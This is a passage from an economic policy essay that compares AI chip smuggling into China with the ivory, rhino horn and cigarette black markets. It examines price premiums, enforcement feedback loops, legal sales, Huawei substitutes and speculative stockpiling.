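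An annual total also can't show what happened after the crackdown in March. Smugglers may have brought in most of the servers early in the year, when a B300 cost less than $1 million, and very few in November, when it cost more than $3 million. The annual figures would then show high volume and high prices, even though smuggling fell as the price rose.

### What a useful series would contain

A proper test needs monthly prices and deliveries for the same chip. Prices should come from completed sales, and deliveries should be dated by when the chips entered China, not when prosecutors announced a case. Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't serve as the deliveries because, for 2024, it divided its annual estimate between quarters according to H100 production three months earlier. Changes between those quarters therefore mostly reflect how fast Nvidia was making chips.

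The series would also have to account for how many chips smugglers could get and how hard governments were trying to stop them. One way is to measure diversion as a share of the restricted chips arriving in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and check whether that share rises after the premium rises.

Even then, researchers would need to separate changes in demand from changes in supply, as Do and colleagues did for ivory by using the price of gold. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s might work similarly, since it pushed Chinese companies towards smuggled chips before the Supermicro charges. If smugglers delivered more B300s as the price rose in January and February 2026, researchers could use the increase to make a first estimate of how strongly supply responds to price. If the price rose 20% and deliveries then rose 10%, for example, the estimated elasticity would be 0.5. The estimate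 would be too low if the Chinese customs officers who held back the H200s were also stopping smuggled servers during those months.

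## Does chip smuggling feed on itself as poaching can?

Poaching can feed on itself because every animal that poachers kill leaves fewer to breed. Smuggling doesn't reduce the number of chips, because Nvidia keeps making more. Smuggling could still make chips scarcer in China if the US government tightened its controls each time a scheme was exposed. There is good evidence for parts of this political loop, but little sign so far that tighter controls lead to more smuggling.

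### Chips in place of elephants

The extinction model describes a population that has to replace itself. A herd of 1,000 elephants that grows by 6% a year gains 60 in its first year. If poachers kill half the herd, the remaining 500 gain only 30. But if smugglers diverted half the chips that arrived in Malaysia one month, Nvidia could send just as many the next. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. It estimates that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025, equal to about 6% of Nvidia's shipments that year.

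Smugglers also pay for most of what they take. A front company that buys servers gives the manufacturer money to make more, whereas a poacher does nothing to help produce more elephants. When chips are scarce everywhere, a smuggled server makes some other customer wait longer, but so does a legal purchase. Some banned chips are also reused. Gamers Nexus met Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from the chips' dead circuit boards.

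Midgette and Gore treat this as a basic difference between wildlife and manufactured contraband, such as the synthetic drugs that have increasingly replaced plant-based ones. They didn't discuss chips, but it seems safe to infer that the contrast applies to them too. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the supply of chips can be as inflexible as that of a slow-growing plant for a while. But a shortage of chips, unlike a shortage of the plant, gives someone a reason to build a factory.

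Another assumption is that each animal costs more to find as the population shrinks. A chip smuggler needs a willing seller, a plausible front company and a route that customs officers won't check. Having already moved a thousand chips doesn't by itself make any of these harder to find. Practice may make the work cheaper. Midgette and Gore note that once a wildlife network has corrupt officials and reliable paperwork, it can add new products at little extra cost.

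Smugglers can run out of helpers who haven't been caught. Midgette and Gore describe couriers as easy to replace, and the same is probably true of small front companies. An insider at a large server maker is much harder to replace. Enforcement therefore determines how the cost of smuggling changes, and a few important arrests could raise it quickly even as chips become more plentiful.

The model also applies only if the price rises as the species disappears. In China, the price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Chips became much more common, but too few of them reached Chinese buyers. The average chip in those shipments has nearly four times the computing power of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. A dealer can store ivory for ten years, but chips stored that long will be obsolete. Better chips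 will keep arriving, although shortages can interrupt the fall in older chips' prices, as they did for A100 servers in 2026.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody can keep hunters out. Nvidia and the server makers can refuse a customer, so they have more control than a ranger with a thousand square kilometres to patrol. But they have less reason than a landowner to use that control, because a landowner loses an elephant to a poacher, while a manufacturer has still been paid for a server that ends up in Shenzhen. A manufacturer's main reasons to check customers are the threat of punishment and bad publicity. Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks.

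### A loop that runs through governments

The strongest case for a spiral in the chip market starts with enforcement. Investigators expose a scheme, the government tightens its controls, and the premium on smuggled chips rises. The extra profit attracts smugglers with more money and better organisation, who move more chips until investigators expose them too. This loop doesn't depend on smugglers using up the chips. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, but there is evidence on each step.

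Exposure sometimes leads to tighter controls. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion in November 2026 when it extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm added that observers expected Congress to scrutinise the government's record on diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The remark suggests that the pressure came from elsewhere in the government.

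At other times, Washington has loosened the rules despite knowing about smuggling, as when it allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. One approved H200 buyer had a Beijing office that appeared vacant and owners with links to a blacklisted fund, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). So this step depends on politics, whereas killing an elephant makes elephants rarer whatever governments decide.

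The evidence is stronger for the next step, in which tighter controls raise the premium. Semafor and the sources who spoke to Reuters both linked the rise in B300 prices to the smuggling crackdown.

Whether high premiums attract better-organised smugglers is much less clear. Ivory shows that a few groups can come to control the trade in a valuable, storable good. Researchers analysed DNA from 4,320 tusks in 49 seizures and found more than 600 family matches between tusks in separate shipments. Midgette and Gore report that as few as three cartels may smuggle most of the ivory that leaves Africa. Chip smuggling also favours people with capital, since a hundred B300 servers cost about $55 million even at American prices.

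But the biggest known chip schemes came before the biggest premiums. Epoch AI counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes in its total through 2025, when a B300 server cost at most about 46% more in China. Large-scale smuggling seems to have depended more on plenty of servers and a reliable customer than on a huge mark-up. Bigger groups that investigators haven't found yet may have entered the trade in 2026.

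Caulkins compared nine illegal trades, from firearms to untaxed tobacco, in *A budding science of illegal markets* (2026) and found that relatively small organisations tend to dominate them. These organisations invest little in research or branding but adapt quickly, often by using tools from the legal economy such as secure messaging. Ferreira reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) that a buyer in Shenzhen who wanted a banned server in November 2026 only had to ask the right person. That doesn't look like a market where only sophisticated syndicates can survive, at least as sellers.

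A crackdown on smugglers raises the premium by cutting deliveries, and the higher premium restores only some of those deliveries. That is why deliveries fell in the earlier example even though the price rose. The loop therefore makes smuggling grow only if the government's response also increases demand for smuggled chips, usually by closing off a legal alternative.

The November 2026 rule should increase demand for smuggled chips by limiting rentals abroad, but it also restricts shipments to countries where smugglers get their servers. The number of chips smuggled could therefore rise or fall.

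A government response that increases smuggling does not necessarily start a spiral. Suppose the response to 100 smuggled servers leads to 50 more, the response to those leads to 25 more, and so on. The extra servers add up to 100 and the growth stops. Smuggling grows without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before, and there are no data to estimate the size of a round.

Smuggling doesn't appear to have fed on itself after the late-2025 crackdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that Chinese developers turned increasingly to renting chips abroad. Washington then restricted those rentals too, as it had earlier restricted the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

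In the wildlife trade, as in the chip trade, buyers move to the next available product and restrictions follow. Midgette and Gore warn that protecting one succulent species may push collectors towards others that the law doesn't cover. When tigers became scarce, traders sold African lion bone instead, and later turned to South American jaguars. So far, this pattern describes the chip trade better than a spiral in which smuggling keeps growing.

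### Will buyers accept a substitute?

Good substitutes would break the loop by keeping the premium down, but some wildlife buyers refuse them. According to Midgette and Gore, demand for some products depends on their being scarce, natural and wild-caught. Traditional Chinese medicine practitioners in one study generally didn't think substitutes worked as well as pangolin scales.

Piano makers had no such objection and replaced ivory keys with synthetic ones, which don't yellow and are generally considered better. Midgette and Gore found no sign that buyers pay extra for ivory on high-end vintage pianos. Chip buyers have more in common with piano makers than with ivory collectors because they need the product for a practical job, so the main obstacles to switching to substitutes should be performance and supply.

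Older Nvidia chips are the easiest substitute because they run the same software. Buyers in China have already turned to them, along with modified gaming cards. Nvidia has moved its production to newer models, so the older chips come from an ageing stock that nobody is replenishing. This part of the chip market is the closest to the wildlife model, but it still lacks buyers who value a chip such as the A100 for its rarity.

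Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, offers a newer alternative, the Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, it has about half the computing performance of the H100. The table compares the 950DT, the version with faster memory, with Nvidia's B300. Computing speed matters most for some tasks and memory speed for others. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. The last row raises the B300's price by the same proportion as the price of a server in Shenzhen in late November.

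| Chip | Price | Calculations per second per dollar | Memory speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 100 billion | 200 MB per second |
| B300 at the American price | $40,000 | 340 billion | 200 MB per second |
| B300 at the Shenzhen premium | $233,000 | 58 billion | 34 MB per second |

At American prices, a dollar buys over three times as much computing from Nvidia as from Huawei. That advantage disappears once a B300 server costs about $1.9 million, a price it had reached by late September 2026. Data from Horinger, a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, also suggest that high prices erase Nvidia's advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A $3.2 million B300 server costs $160,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding the building to house it.

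These comparisons overstate Huawei's position because they use theoretical performance, and Nvidia's software lets customers achieve more of it in practice. Even so, the gap is so wide that anyone paying $3 million for a smuggled server probably couldn't get enough Ascend chips, or couldn't use them for the job.

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to move to a new kind of chip than training one. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, now serves substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, the typical request began to get an answer in 277 milliseconds and then received about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input, which helps explain the speed. The code it released also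 runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company hasn't abandoned American hardware.

Developers can also train models on Huawei's chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei did the main training run of a model with 505 billion parameters, or learned numbers, entirely on Ascend 910B chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei used at least 1,000 of the newer 910C chips for later stages of training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models. But software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation, so Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training and to use Chinese ones at extra cost when they had to.

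Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek would charge $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its V4-Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. The smaller V4-Flash cost $0.28. Prices also reflect profit margins, so they measure efficiency only roughly, but a model that needs fewer chips per answer reduces the pressure to buy smuggled ones. This effect may not last if low prices attract many more users. Chinese companies' token use multiplied in early 2026, and the B300's price still rose.

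### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that they have given Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's share of AI servers in China fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, according to Mills, while Chinese designers' share reached 41%. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek is helping to improve Huawei's software because it "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

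Washington and Beijing have both pushed buyers towards Huawei, Beijing by blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. A larger market share is also weak evidence that there are enough chips to meet demand.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is nearly twice the computing power that smugglers brought into China in 2025, but less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

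The ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many of them it can supply. Some of the smuggling has also moved from finished chips to the memory used in substitute chips, much as the trade in tiger bone moved to lion bone.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred the chips inside from Huawei's sales. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

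DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which would leave only half for all other buyers.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand is growing exponentially. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026. But the broader argument fits the price evidence. If Huawei were close to filling the gap, Chinese companies wouldn't be paying five or six times the American price for a B300 server. The controls have probably made Chinese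 chip sales grow faster, but not nearly enough to end the shortage.

### Which illegal market do chips resemble?

Caulkins proposes sorting illegal markets by the harm that leads governments to ban them. Some supply goods stolen from a common heritage, such as wildlife and antiquities. Others help people commit further crimes, as gun dealers and money launderers do, or undermine an authority's rights, as sellers of untaxed cigarettes and counterfeits do. The rest, such as drug and gambling markets, harm the user or the seller. He didn't classify smuggled chips, which fit more than one of these groups.

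Wildlife is a poor match for smuggled chips, because a chip is private property that someone made and sold. Counterfeit goods aren't a much better match. Kennedy, in *A descriptive analysis for the markets for counterfeit products*, defines counterfeiting as the unauthorised use of a trademark, but a smuggled B300 is a genuine Nvidia product.

Chip smuggling works most like the trade in untaxed cigarettes. Most illegal tobacco in the United States consists of genuine brands that smugglers buy where taxes are low and sell where they are high. Chip smugglers also buy a legal product in one place and sell it where the rules make it more valuable. In *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, Kenkel and Phillips emphasise the large legal market alongside the illegal one. The illegal market accounts for about 10% of the cigarettes people smoke worldwide.

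Smokers, however, buy smuggled cigarettes because they cost less than legal ones, so the tax limits how much a smuggler can charge. Chinese companies cannot buy B300s legally, so the price of a smuggled B300 has no similar limit.

The reason for restricting chips is closer to the reason for arms control, because the US government worries about what the buyer will do with them. The November 2026 rule applies to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. But unlike someone who robs a shop with an illegal gun, a Chinese start-up that runs a chatbot on a smuggled server isn't committing a further crime.

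If chip smuggling is more like cigarette smuggling than poaching, it should continue as long as the price gap makes it worthwhile, and shrink when legal supply or better substitutes close the gap. Cigarette smuggling has lasted for decades without making cigarettes harder to manufacture.

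## Do bans, legal sales and stockpiles work the same way for chips?

If chip smuggling works like cigarette smuggling, selling the chips legally should reduce it. Conservationists have argued for decades about whether legal sales reduce ivory smuggling. They have also found that traders may rush to trade before a ban takes effect, and some economists fear that speculators will hoard products from a species in the hope that it goes extinct. The chip trade has also had bans, licensed sales and stockpiles, so we can check each of these lessons against it.

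### Traders rush to beat a ban

A country that wants CITES to ban trade in a species must normally circulate its proposal at least 150 days before the meeting that votes on it, and the ban takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Traders who watch for these proposals therefore have about eight months to catch and export animals before the ban. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (2007) that last-minute bans can increase trade, and that managing the trade earlier makes more sense.

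The economists Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams looked for such rushes among the 41 mammals and 20 reptiles that CITES banned from trade between 1979 and 2018. Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, reports that they found large spikes in legal trade before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans. After a ban, the probability of being endangered or worse fell by up to 17% for mammals and rose by up to 42.6% for reptiles, compared with species that traders could still sell.

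Mialon and colleagues suggested that reptiles are easier than mammals to rush to market. Most of the reptiles in the study weigh far less, and a tortoise is easy to catch. More reptiles also die in transit, so a rush may remove more animals from the wild than appear in the trade figures.

The reptile result is based on only 20 species, and the researchers had no historical data on other conservation measures. Governments may also ban trade in a reptile when its decline is already speeding up, which would make the ban look harmful even if it helped. The trade spikes are easier to interpret than the later changes in status, because the coming ban is the only obvious reason for traders to hurry then.

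Research on the long-run effect of bans is more encouraging. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (*Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife*, 2020) followed 7,379 vertebrate populations in 158 countries. Populations grew by about 20% between 11 and 15 years after CITES listed their species, and by about 50% after more than 20 years. Countries with strong enforcement accounted for the gains. Challender, ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues (*A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES*, 2025) objected that this method credits the treaty with improvements that other conservation work may have caused. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures on conservation* found that the few existing evaluations disagree, and that some bans may simply have driven the trade in rhinos, pangolins and lions underground.

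### Chip buyers get less warning

The United States usually gives chip buyers much less notice than CITES gives wildlife traders. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China. Buyers had no announced deadline, so the 2022 controls are a poor test of whether they rush to buy before a ban, as wildlife traders have done.

Chinese companies had more warning in 2023, because reports that Washington would tighten its rules had circulated for months. In August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion of this was for 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. BIS published its new rule in October with a 30-day delay before the chip restrictions took effect. Less than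 a week later, the US government told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately, before the $4 billion of chips for 2024 were due.

Something similar happened with the H20. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of these chips in the first three months of 2025. Fear of a ban was probably one reason, but the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's models had also increased demand. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chips to China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended later that month, and told investors that the new rule had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion.

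Chip buyers rush to beat a ban, as reptile traders do, but they can't bring in as much as they order. Chips are easy to transport, but a customer may have to wait months for a factory to make them. With a few weeks' notice, a buyer can get only what is already in stock, as the people who emptied Taiwanese shops of gaming cards did in October 2023. A control that takes effect immediately blocks the orders that haven't been delivered. CITES can't easily impose controls that quickly, because its members have to debate and vote on each proposal in public.

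A successful rush to beat a ban also does more lasting damage to wildlife than to chip controls. A tortoise exported beforehand will never breed in the wild again, whereas stockpiled chips weaken the controls only until the chips become outdated. Stockpiled parts can weaken them for longer, as Huawei's stock of foreign memory does.

### The ivory sale of 2008

In 1999, ten years after CITES banned the international ivory trade, it let three African countries sell stockpiled ivory to Japan. The legal ivory was meant to take customers from poachers. Nobody could tell whether it worked, because there were no baseline data on poaching. CITES then set up the carcass-monitoring programme used in the poaching studies described earlier, and in July 2008 it approved another sale, to both China and Japan. That autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45.

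Hsiang and Sekar (2016) explained in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* why such a sale could either reduce or increase poaching. A customer who buys legal ivory no longer needs the illegal kind. But a legal market may remove the stigma of owning ivory, which brings in new customers, and it may help smugglers pass off their goods as legal.

Suppose each $1 rise in the illegal price leads poachers to supply 1 kg more and buyers to want 1 kg less. The government then sells 100 kg of legal ivory, which cuts black-market demand by 100 kg. The table shows the effect of the sale alone and with two side effects: 80 kg of new demand for illegal ivory, and an extra 60 kg that smugglers are willing to supply at any given price.

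| Effects of a 100 kg legal sale | Illegal price | Illegal sales | Legal and illegal sales together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to legal ivory | −$50 | −50 kg | +50 kg |
| They switch, and new customers arrive | −$10 | −10 kg | +90 kg |
| They switch, and smuggling gets easier | −$80 | −20 kg | +80 kg |
| All three | −$40 | +20 kg | +120 kg |

Even without side effects, 100 kg of legal ivory displaces only 50 kg of illegal ivory, because the lower price attracts some buyers back to the black market. In the last row, illegal sales rise even though the price falls. Hsiang and Sekar therefore warned that a falling price doesn't prove a legal sale has worked.

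To see what happened in practice, they used annual elephant carcass records from 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013. Like Do and colleagues, they measured poaching as the share of carcasses that came from poached elephants. They allowed each site to have its own average and looked for a sudden change in 2008. They estimated that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66% and smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. Natural elephant deaths, Chinese purchases of other precious materials and the poaching of other species showed no similar jump.

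### The dispute over the ivory estimate

Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had helped analyse the same monitoring data, disputed the result, partly because of how it weighted sites. If a site with two carcasses counts as much as one with two hundred, a few chance discoveries at small sites can move the average. CITES's own reports, which account for the number of carcasses, describe a steady rise in poaching from 2006. If poaching was already rising then, the sale can't have started it, though it could still have made it worse.

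Hsiang and Sekar defended their choices on weighting and aggregation in a published reply. In the 2019 revision of their paper, they also report that the result holds when they replace the poached share with the number of poached elephants, and when they use a second version of the CITES data that differs from the first at 18 points. Those checks make a data error less likely to explain the result, but they don't settle whether each site or each carcass should count equally, which depends on whether we want to know about the typical park or the typical elephant.

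Timing is another weakness. CITES announced the sale in July 2008, but the analysis counts the whole year as "after" the announcement because CITES would not release monthly figures. Any elephants killed in the first half of the year therefore count towards the effect of an announcement made later. Hsiang and Sekar argued that traders could hardly have foreseen the decision before 2008.

Some supporters of legal sales said the sale failed because it was too small to satisfy demand, or because China and Japan charged too much for the legal ivory. Hsiang and Sekar replied that in their model the amount sold changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so if selling 100 kg increases poaching, selling 1,000 kg increases it more. This follows from their assumption of straight-line supply and demand, and a sale big enough to flood the market could have a different effect.

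The evidence gives little reason to think the 2008 sale reduced poaching. It is much less certain that the sale caused the surge, because there was only one such sale and Chinese buyers were getting richer at the same time.

### When a legal product is good cover

In China, every legal ivory carving larger than a trinket needed a card with its photograph. Hsiang and Sekar quote the journalist Bryan Christy, who found that dealers sold carvings but kept the cards and reused them for similar-looking smuggled pieces. The cards became valuable enough to trade.

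Chen and ’t Sas-Rolfes, in *Theoretical analysis of a simple permit system for selling synthetic wildlife goods*, modelled this problem for lab-grown rhino horn. They assumed that nobody could tell it from real horn and that anyone, including poachers, could buy a permit to sell it. In their model, synthetic horn discourages poaching by lowering the price, but the permits encourage poaching by helping poachers launder their horn.

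A poacher without a permit sells horn at price *p* but loses a share *s* of it to the police and pays a penalty *F* each time. A permit costs *g* and removes that risk. Buying one makes sense if

*g* < *s*(*p* + *F*)

Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes illustrated this with rough figures for China, where horn sold for $26,000 per kilogram, the chance of capture was 20% and the penalty was equivalent to $25,000. At that price, a poacher would pay up to $10,200 for a permit. Synthetic horn would lower the price of horn and make a permit less valuable. In their simulation, no poacher bought a permit that cost $10,000 or more. Poaching fell in every example they ran, even when permits were cheap enough for poachers to use.

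The result depends on how buyers respond to price. The example starts with 2,572 kg of real horn, and laboratories can add up to 1,000 kg. If poachers kept selling the same amount, the price would fall to about $13,500 with a demand elasticity of −0.5, but only to about $22,100 with an elasticity of −2. The fall would be smaller in both cases if some poachers gave up, as the example expects. Legal supply is therefore most effective when buyers are reluctant to go without the product. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes also noted that a legal product could reduce stigma and so weaken the price effect.

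Their model uses assumed costs because high-quality synthetic horn was still in development. The closest real example they cite is mammoth ivory, which is legal in China. Other researchers concluded that mammoth ivory imports had helped lower both elephant ivory prices and poaching. This suggests a legal substitute can work for ivory even if the 2008 sale didn't.

### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing stopped

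The United States has twice allowed sales to China of a chip that it had blocked, and both times Beijing limited the sales. After Washington reversed its H20 ban in July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator called some American graphics chips a security risk and asked about hidden back doors, as Gamers Nexus noted. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

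The H200 followed a longer version of the same course. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export it to China case by case. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), exporters had to show that sales would not harm American supply or security, have the chips tested by a third party and prevent prohibited users from accessing them remotely. The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on chips shipped to China through the United States.

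By May, the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported at the same time that the group of licensed buyers was growing.

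Beijing let in the first H200 deliveries in August, approving import licences case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and domestic chips for inference. Two unnamed people told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

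Later that month Nvidia stopped all licensed shipments. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. At Nvidia's implied list price for China, about $27,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 87,000 H200s. The previous quarter's sales could add at most about 32,000. The stockpile in Hong Kong is supposedly five times as large as these two figures combined, and if Kessler was right, nearly all of it arrived in under four months. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips, which would then not yet count as sales. The estimate could also be too high, or some of the chips may have come without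 a licence.

### Did legal sales reduce smuggling?

Demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken after Washington promised in July 2025 to allow H20 sales. But very few legal H20s arrived, so we can learn little from this about the effect of a large legal supply.

The H200 permission did not have that effect. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. In September, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) still described a trade worth billions of dollars. But Beijing kept most of the legal chips out, whereas the ivory sold in 2008 was delivered, so this isn't evidence that legal supply fails to compete with smuggling.

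Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would be a better test, if Beijing allowed it. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide more computing power than Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. Demand for smuggled chips has probably become less elastic as other options have closed, so the horn model implies that prices would fall sharply, at least for the H200 and older chips. Buyers who need a B300 might not switch so easily.

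Attracting new customers through legal sales is less of a worry for chips than it was for ivory, because Chinese companies already want Nvidia chips and attach little stigma to smuggled ones. A legal sale could still increase later demand by keeping developers used to Nvidia's software. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave keeping developers used to that software as a reason to sell the H20 in 2025. If those developers later want more chips than the licences allow, some may turn to smugglers.

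The legal sale of an inferior chip is closer to the sale of mammoth ivory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards by October 2026, according to AsiaOne. The cards comply with US rules and have a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. If Nvidia delivers them and Chinese customs officers let them in, companies could use them for some of the work they now do on smuggled hardware.

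The US chip controls, however, are meant to limit China's computing power, and a legal chip adds as much of that as a smuggled one. Conservationists want fewer dead elephants, so synthetic ivory helps if it replaces even a little real ivory. In the first row of the ivory table, 100 units of legal supply remove 50 illegal units and leave buyers with 50 more in total. A conservationist would welcome that result, but the same result with chips would increase China's computing power.

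Legal sales of chips would therefore probably reduce smuggling, perhaps more reliably than legal sales of ivory reduce poaching, but only by giving China more chips overall. The US government might accept that if it valued the revenue, the ability to set conditions on how buyers use the chips, or the information it gets from licences.

### Can a legal chip disguise a smuggled one?

A smuggled H200 is physically the same product as a licensed one, so the licensed trade could hide it. A B300 is a different model and can't pass for an H200 if anyone looks inside the server. Licensing one chip model therefore gives cover only to smugglers of that model, whereas legal ivory can hide ivory from any elephant.

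An H200 in China is much less suspicious now that licensed sales have begun, and it can be hard to tell whether one was smuggled. On 21 October 2026, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US trade blacklist, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each. EconoTimes points out that the notice doesn't show where the cards came from or whether the university received them.

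Even so, cover at the point of sale isn't worth much. The trade is legal under Chinese law, so a dealer in Shenzhen has little need for a forged licence. The permit formula gives a rough value for cover. Suppose smugglers lose 1% of H200 servers, sell the rest for 6 million yuan ($878,000) each and pay a fine of twice the $220,000 list price for each one they lose. Avoiding that risk is worth about $13,000 per server, or 1.5% of the sale price. A poacher in the rhino horn example would pay up to 39% of the horn's sale price for a permit, because he faces a much greater risk of capture.

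Cover is far more valuable at the start of the supply chain, where a smuggler has to persuade a manufacturer to sell, and a licence provides it. Laundering through fake or untrustworthy licensees is therefore a more serious danger for chips than mixing smuggled goods with legal ones. One approved buyer's apparently vacant Beijing office was an early warning. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that two approved buyers had ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military. Nobody has shown that these two companies passed their chips on, but if they did, the chips would have needed no disguise because the buyers were licensed.

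### Betting on extinction

"Banking on extinction" (2012), by Charles Mason, Erwin Bulte and Richard Horan, explores how someone who stockpiles a species' horns or bones could profit from its extinction. While the animals survive, poachers compete with the owner of the stockpile. Once the animals are gone, that competition ends and the owner can sell at a much higher price. A speculator with a large enough stockpile might therefore gain by encouraging poachers to kill the remaining animals.

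Suppose a speculator owns 10 tonnes of horn worth $20,000 per kilogram and could earn 10% a year on other investments. He expects that if rhinos died out, the price would reach $60,000 in ten years. That future price is worth about $23,100 today, so waiting gains him $3,100 per kilogram, or $31 million in total. He could spend anything less than that on speeding up the extinction and still profit. Someone with 10 kg would gain only $31,000, too little to pay for exterminating a species.

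Michael Kremer and Charles Morcom showed in "Elephants" (2000) that traders' expectations can be enough to cause extinction, even if no single trader sets out to cause it. If many traders think elephants will die out, they store ivory, which raises today's price and leads poachers to kill more elephants. If they expect elephants to survive, they have no reason to hoard, and the elephants may survive. Kremer and Morcom suggested that a government could make hoarding unprofitable by building its own stockpile and threatening to sell it if elephant numbers fell too low.

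Both arguments are theoretical. Traders store ivory, and Hsiang and Sekar mention that Chinese state television promoted it as an investment after the 2008 sale. This is evidence of speculation on price, which is much more common than deliberately betting on extinction. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes left speculators out of their horn model and called for research on them.

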